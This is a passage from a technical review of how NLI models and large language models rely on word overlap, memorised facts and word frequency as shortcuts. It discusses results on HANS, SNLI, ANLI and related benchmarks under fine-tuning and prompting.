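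Retraining the head can work on other tasks. Models that detect toxic online comments associate mentions of certain identities with toxicity, and in one experiment retraining the head raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-classified group from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Ravuru and Srivastava think the encoder already separated the classes well on that task. The failure on NLI is therefore evidence against simply repairing the head there, but not against the method in general.

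### Drift towards a constant prediction

Overlap could also have less influence on unfamiliar text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, networks' outputs often approach a constant, usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each label in the training data, so a model trained on MNLI would drift towards a probability of about one third for each label.

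In the proposed mechanism, training tunes the network's weights to a small number of directions in which the vectors of familiar inputs lie. Vectors of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so less of their signal passes through each layer. In the last layers, constants such as b increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small image networks with the kind of rescaling that encoders such as BERT apply to their vectors at every layer, so this rescaling does not necessarily prevent the effect.

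If only a fraction c of the signal remains, the log-odds become c(w · h) + b, and the cue weight shrinks to c(w · Δ). Suppose b is 0, other evidence gives a pair log-odds of 4, and high overlap adds 2.

| Signal remaining | Cue weight | Probability without the cue | Probability with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
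| 25% | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.087 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.599 | 0.646 | 0.047 |

The cue weight falls steadily, but the effect on the probability rises more than fivefold before it declines. On a moderately unfamiliar dataset, a model could therefore seem more dependent on overlap even though every cue has lost weight. A higher correlation between overlap and confidence on such data would not be evidence against drift.

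The evidence that language models' outputs drift toward a constant is thin. Kang and colleagues tested mostly on images. Their only text experiment trained DistilBERT on Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews by other users. To make the difference larger, they kept only the test reviews that the model misclassified. Models are usually less certain when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average output closer to the constant. They studied the mechanism behind the drift only in image networks.

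HANS doesn't fit the pattern of predictions drifting toward one third for each label. Its sentences are easy to distinguish from MNLI's, yet DistilBERT labelled 94 percent of them "entailment" in Delbari and Pilehvar's experiment. If its predictions had drifted, it would have favoured non-entailment, which combines neutral and contradiction. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' finding that BERT is overconfident on HANS is also evidence against drift.

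Kang and colleagues describe a similar exception. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs and added speckled noise to the test images. The outputs moved further from the constant, towards higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Strong cues can apparently prevent drift towards the constant when they are common in the unfamiliar data, and every HANS pair has complete word overlap.

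WNLI fits better in one respect, because Adila and Kang's model tended to label its entailments as non-entailment, as a model near the constant would. But nearly all WNLI examples also have high word overlap, so it is unclear why drift would prevail there and not on HANS. The model's errors on WNLI may be due more to the difficulty of resolving its pronouns than to the unfamiliarity of its sentences.

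### What the accounts predict about cue weight

A badly placed threshold leaves the cue weight unchanged on unfamiliar text, and drift reduces it. Delbari and Pilehvar's account does not predict whether the weight rises or falls. They suggest that fine-tuning arranges the vectors of MNLI pairs without penalizing changes to the vectors of other pairs. A change in overlap might then move an unfamiliar pair's vector more or less than a familiar one's, and the result could vary between datasets and seeds.

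Adila and Kang argue that models find less evidence besides word overlap in unfamiliar text. This could be true even if models gave overlap the same weight as in familiar text. For that weight to be larger, the encoder would have to respond more strongly to overlap in unfamiliar text.

None of these experiments measured that response on both kinds of data. Separability on HANS can't reveal it, because every pair has the same overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava edited pairs from MNLI, so their measurements cover only in-distribution data. Researchers could make similar edits to MNLI and RTE pairs and record both Δ and w · Δ. If w · Δ were larger on RTE, the length of Δ and its angle to w would show whether the encoder moves the vectors further or moves them closer to the direction that raises the head's entailment score.

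## Prompted and fine-tuned large language models

BERT and its relatives learn NLI from a labelled training set, so it is clear which test pairs come from the same source. A large language model (LLM) is a much larger network that learns to continue text, and it can label NLI pairs without such a training set. Researchers use LLMs for NLI in three ways:

- Zero-shot: the prompt describes the task and gives only the pair in question.
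- In-context: the prompt also includes a few labelled examples, but the model's parameters do not change.
- Fine-tuned: the model trains further on labelled pairs, as BERT does.

Results from zero-shot prompts may not hold when prompts include examples, and vice versa. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B did very badly zero-shot, sometimes near chance, so the researchers put four worked examples in every prompt.

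### What counts as out-of-distribution

An LLM's pretraining data is usually either secret or too large to search. McKenna and colleagues had to use Google's counts of phrases in books to estimate how often certain phrases appeared in their models' pretraining data. Researchers can therefore call a premise-hypothesis pair in-distribution or out-of-distribution only relative to the fine-tuning set or the examples in the prompt, whose contents they know.

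In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) prompted models with eight pairs from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a dataset similar to MNLI but from a single domain. They treated HANS as OOD, but it has been public since 2019, so the models may have seen it during pre-training. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of detecting such exposure in OPT and OLMo2, two families of freely available models. The results were mostly inconclusive, although they suggest that the models had not memorized the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data is public, but searching it was harder than the researchers expected.

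This also weakens Adila and Kang's argument, which assumes that OOD text contains little that the model has learned to recognize. Passives and conditional clauses are common in an LLM's training data, whatever its prompt contains. The LLM may have had less exposure to a dataset's conventions about what counts as an entailment.

### Fine-tuning closed-source models

In *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models through company services that don't give customers access to the parameters. They trained each model on 10,000 SNLI pairs with five seeds, and compared the results with those of encoders trained on all of the roughly 550,000 SNLI pairs.

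They divided the OOD sets by difficulty, labeling as "challenge" those on which their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 percent. The challenge sets include three rounds of ANLI, which people wrote to fool NLI models, and COPA-NLI, a new set about likely causes and effects. The "standard" sets include MNLI and SciTail, a set of science questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Labelled pairs | SNLI | Challenge sets | Standard sets |
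|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large (encoder) | about 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Command R, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in-context | 3 in the prompt | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |

The fine-tuned LLMs do about as well as the encoder on SNLI. Their advantage over it is at most 3 points on the standard sets and 11 to 17 points on the challenge sets.

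GPT-4o-mini did better on both groups of OOD sets when prompted with only three examples than when fine-tuned, which suggests that fine-tuning made it less robust. However, only the prompted model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. A fairer comparison is between models fine-tuned on 5,000 and 20,000 pairs. The larger training set raised accuracy on SNLI from 92.2 to 92.8 percent but lowered the standard average from 81.0 to 79.2.

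About three quarters of that loss came from SciTail, where accuracy fell from 76.5 to 69.7 percent. The drop need not come from a shortcut, because the two datasets label entailment differently. Stacey and colleagues point out that "The boy has one head" is labeled an entailment in SNLI without explicit evidence, while "One example of matter is water" is not always labeled one in SciTail. A model that learns SNLI's convention more thoroughly will make more mistakes on SciTail even if it doesn't rely on word overlap.

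Averages can also mislead by hiding differences between test sets. The researchers trained DeBERTa-large with a *product of experts*, which combines the model's predictions during training with those of a deliberately biased model, so that the main model learns what the bias cannot explain. Average accuracy on the challenge sets rose by 5.6 points. But accuracy on one set, which consists of implied entailments, rose from 45.8 to 89.8 percent, while the average of the other five fell by about 2 points. Since the right answer on that set is always "entailment," the model may just have given that answer more often.

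### Choosing the training pairs

Stacey and colleagues then found that replacing about 15 percent of the 10,000 pairs with the SNLI pairs on which GPT-4o-mini was least certain raised the challenge average by 1.5 points and the standard average by 0.7. Most of the gain on the challenge sets came from COPA-NLI, which rose by 7.5 points. When they repeated the experiment with MNLI as the training set, the challenge average rose by 1.4 points, but COPA-NLI did not improve.

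Using pairs the model had misclassified did not help. One of the researchers inspected 50 of these pairs and disagreed with the labels of 54 percent, compared with 24 percent of the uncertain pairs and 4 percent of ordinary SNLI pairs.

Short pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written and labelled before fine-tuning raised the standard average by 3.7 points and lowered the challenge average by 0.8. Half of the gain on the standard sets came from SciTail. The in-context model had already done well there, so the generated pairs may mostly have restored how GPT-4o-mini labelled pairs before it learned SNLI's conventions. This would also explain why the pairs did not help on the standard sets when the training data was MNLI, since the model fine-tuned on MNLI already scored 85.6 percent on SciTail.

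Generated pairs may also introduce new shortcuts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b write hypotheses for part of SNLI. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy, so the hypotheses must contain strong clues to the label. These clues can't explain all of the gains that Stacey and colleagues found, because accuracy also rose by about a point on MNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses.

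COPA-NLI comes closest to measuring reliance on overlap directly, because each pair has a twin in which the two possible causes or effects swap places and the label changes. The twins contain the same words, so a model that used only the overlap score would get exactly half of them right. DeBERTa-large scored 51 percent, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini 56 and fine-tuned Gemini-2.0-Flash 76. But a model could also fail on these pairs because it doesn't know which cause or effect is more likely.

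### HANS with examples and explanations in the prompt

Honda and Oka tested LLMs on HANS. They compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight labelled SNLI pairs: one with only the labels, one with an explanation of each correct label, and one with an explanation for every possible label. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. With the last kind of prompt, the model also had to argue for each label before choosing the one with the best support. They report accuracy averaged over four runs, each with up to 500 test pairs.

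| Model | SNLI, labels only | SNLI, all labels explained | HANS, labels only | HANS, correct label explained | HANS, all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 89.8 | 82.7 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 87.2 | 84.0 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 85.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 59.6 | 66.1 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |

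Explaining every label helped Gemini-2.0-Flash most, by 12 points. For GPT-4o, the 0.8-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Accuracy on SNLI fell for every model except DeepSeek-R1-8B. The researchers suggest that copying patterns in the examples works well on test pairs from the same source, and that the explanations weaken those patterns.

Accuracies on SNLI and HANS aren't directly comparable because SNLI has three labels and HANS has two. This is probably why DeepSeek-R1-8B scores higher on HANS, even though HANS is the out-of-distribution set.

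Honda and Oka do not report HANS accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the HEUR score is unknown. But the overall accuracy limits it. If half of the pairs are entailed and the overall accuracy is A percent, accuracy on the supporting pairs is at most 100 and accuracy on the contradicting pairs is then 2A − 100. Therefore

HEUR ≤ 2(100 − A).

GPT-4o has a HEUR of at most about 24 with labels only. After one epoch, BERT-base had a HEUR of 94 on the part of HANS that targets lexical overlap, so GPT-4o follows the heuristic far less often. The upper bound for Gemini-2.0-Flash is 54 with labels only and 29 with every label explained. Its actual HEUR could be much lower in both cases, so the explanations may not have reduced it.

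Splitting the results by label would be particularly useful here because the prompts also seem to change how readily a model gives each answer. The researchers examined 42 ANLI pairs on which GPT-4o's answer depended on whether the prompt explained one label or all of them. Explaining all the labels changed the answer from "neutral" to another label in 24 cases and from another label to "neutral" in 14.

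Ravuru and Srivastava report results for part of HANS by label, though only for BERT-base. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 52.4 percent accuracy on all of HANS but 9.5 percent on the non-entailed pairs that target lexical overlap. A product of experts built on the shortcuts they had discovered raised these figures to 63.8 and 54.3 percent, although the second figure had a standard deviation of 19 points across three seeds. The non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a gain of 45 points on them adds only 7.5 points to overall accuracy.

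### Whether one test set predicts another

Good results on HANS do not guarantee good results on other benchmarks. Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa-large averaged 96 percent on the lexical overlap part of HANS, more than GPT-4o scored on the whole set. But the RoBERTa-large that Stacey and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 28 to 43 percent on the three rounds of ANLI.

Boglioni and colleagues examined this by fine-tuning OPT and OLMo2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 pairs from SNLI or MNLI. They reused the part of the network that predicts the next word instead of adding a new classifier head, much as Utama and colleagues had done with RoBERTa. The accuracies below are for the largest model in each family, trained on 128 SNLI pairs. All the datasets have two labels here, so chance is 50 percent.

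| Model | SNLI | MNLI | RTE | SciTail | HANS | WNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2-32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 70.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 69.6 |

The models do about equally well on MNLI and RTE. OLMo2 is better on the high-overlap sets (HANS, WNLI and PAWS) and worse on SciTail. These results might suggest that OLMo2 relies less on overlap and that any one of the three high-overlap sets would have revealed it.

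But two models differ in many ways, including their pretraining data. Boglioni and colleagues therefore also tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Accuracy on most test sets tends to rise together as a model learns the task, so they removed this common trend. For each OOD set, they fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and took the residual

e = actual OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy.

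If a model scores 60 percent on HANS at a point where the curve predicts 56, the residual is 4 points. The *partial correlation* of two OOD sets is the correlation between their residuals during fine-tuning. If it is positive, the model tends to do better than expected on both sets at the same time.

The correlations between test sets followed no general pattern. Two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and correlations were not stronger for larger models. If a single tendency to rely on overlap varied during training, performance on HANS, WNLI and PAWS should have risen and fallen together in every model.

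The evidence against such a tendency is weaker than it looks, because some accuracies hardly changed. OPT's accuracy on WNLI stayed between 50 and 52 percent at every size, so its residuals there may be mostly noise. A change in how readily a model answers "entailment" can also raise accuracy on one set while lowering it on another. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a model's robustness by HANS alone.

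### Shared words in the models' vectors

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of shared words inside LLMs. They used sets of three sentences: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. For example, the anchor might be "The judge paid the actor," the paraphrase "The actor got money from the judge," and the distractor "The actor paid the judge."

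At each layer, they computed a vector for every sentence and measured the distances between them. The model succeeds on a set if

distance(anchor, paraphrase) < min[distance(anchor, distractor), distance(paraphrase, distractor)].

If the distances had nothing to do with meaning or wording, the model would succeed a third of the time.

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Instruction-tuned versions did about as well as the base models up to the middle of the network and improved faster after it. Models trained to judge similarity of meaning almost always succeeded when the distractor changed a name, but often failed when it changed an attribute or who did what to whom. HANS contains many pairs of this last kind.

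Shared words had the most influence in the middle layers, where a linear classifier was worst at identifying which words a sentence contained. Two sentences can therefore have similar vectors because of their wording, even when the individual words are hard to identify from those vectors.

These distances don't measure how much overlap affects an NLI answer, because they count every direction in the vector equally, including those that don't affect the label. An LLM could place "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" close together and still label the pair correctly, as Delbari and Pilehvar's classifiers did with BERT's vectors for HANS. But Rizwan and colleagues give some evidence that overlap also affects the output. When they edited a fact in a model's weights, the model's predictions also changed for sentences that shared words with the edited fact.

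### Judging the hypothesis by what the model already knows

Pre-training can also teach shortcuts unrelated to word overlap. McKenna and colleagues tested for *attestation bias*, a tendency to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis appeared in the model's training data, regardless of the premise. They asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, then paired the hypothesis with a random premise about the same people or things. For example, the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas." The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if they had labelled the hypothesis true.

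In another experiment, the researchers replaced the names in each pair with others of the same type. For example, "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice" might become sentences about Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. The label stays the same, and the overlap score stays almost the same because the new names appear in both sentences. However, the share of entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92.3 percent to 66.5 percent with rare names and 55.3 percent with common ones. Overlap can't explain this drop, which could instead come from the loss of remembered facts.

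The researchers also compared pairs on which attestation gives the right answer with pairs on which it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. Replacing the names with placeholders such as "location X" narrowed the gap from 74 points to 48, which suggests that memory caused a good part of it.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) builds on this finding and distinguishes attestation bias, which comes from pre-training, from the clues in hypotheses that models learn from a labelled dataset. The distinction matters for OOD tests because changing the fine-tuning set can remove the clues but not what the model learned in pre-training.

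McKenna and colleagues also found that LLMs are biased towards answering "entailment" when the hypothesis's verb phrase is more common in ordinary text than the premise's. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found this frequency pattern among the entailed pairs of NLI datasets and report that fine-tuning makes LLMs rely on it more. Two of the three had worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication. Like overlap, frequency is partly real evidence of entailment, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and "sprint" entails "run" but not the reverse.

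### Cue use when other evidence is missing

In their studies of fine-tuning and prompting, Stacey and colleagues, Honda and Oka, and Boglioni and colleagues compare accuracy in and out of distribution. Cheng and colleagues compare the use of a cue before and after fine-tuning. None of these studies measures how much word overlap changes a model's answers on in-distribution pairs compared with out-of-distribution pairs.

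McKenna and colleagues come closest to testing Adila and Kang's idea, though with a different cue. They replaced names with placeholders, which keeps a model from using facts it remembers, much as unfamiliar text is supposed to remove the evidence a model has learned to recognize. The models then gave fewer false "entailment" answers overall, but word frequency had a greater effect. They were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to give such an answer when the frequencies favoured it, a larger ratio than with the original names.

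As with overlap, the remaining cue's effect on the answer can grow while its weight stays the same, so this result may not reflect heavier reliance on that cue. If frequency always doubles the odds of answering "entailment," it raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.67, a ratio of 1.3, and a probability of 0.1 to 0.18, a ratio of 1.8. The models answered "entailment" less often with placeholders, so the ratio should increase somewhat even with the same cue weight.

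The same effect appears in accuracy. On the dataset of short sentences used in these experiments, the accuracy gap between pairs where frequency gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one widened for all three models, from an average of 10 points to 16. On pairs from the first RTE competition, the average gap widened from 15 points to 17, almost entirely because of LLaMA, while the gap for GPT-3.5 narrowed.
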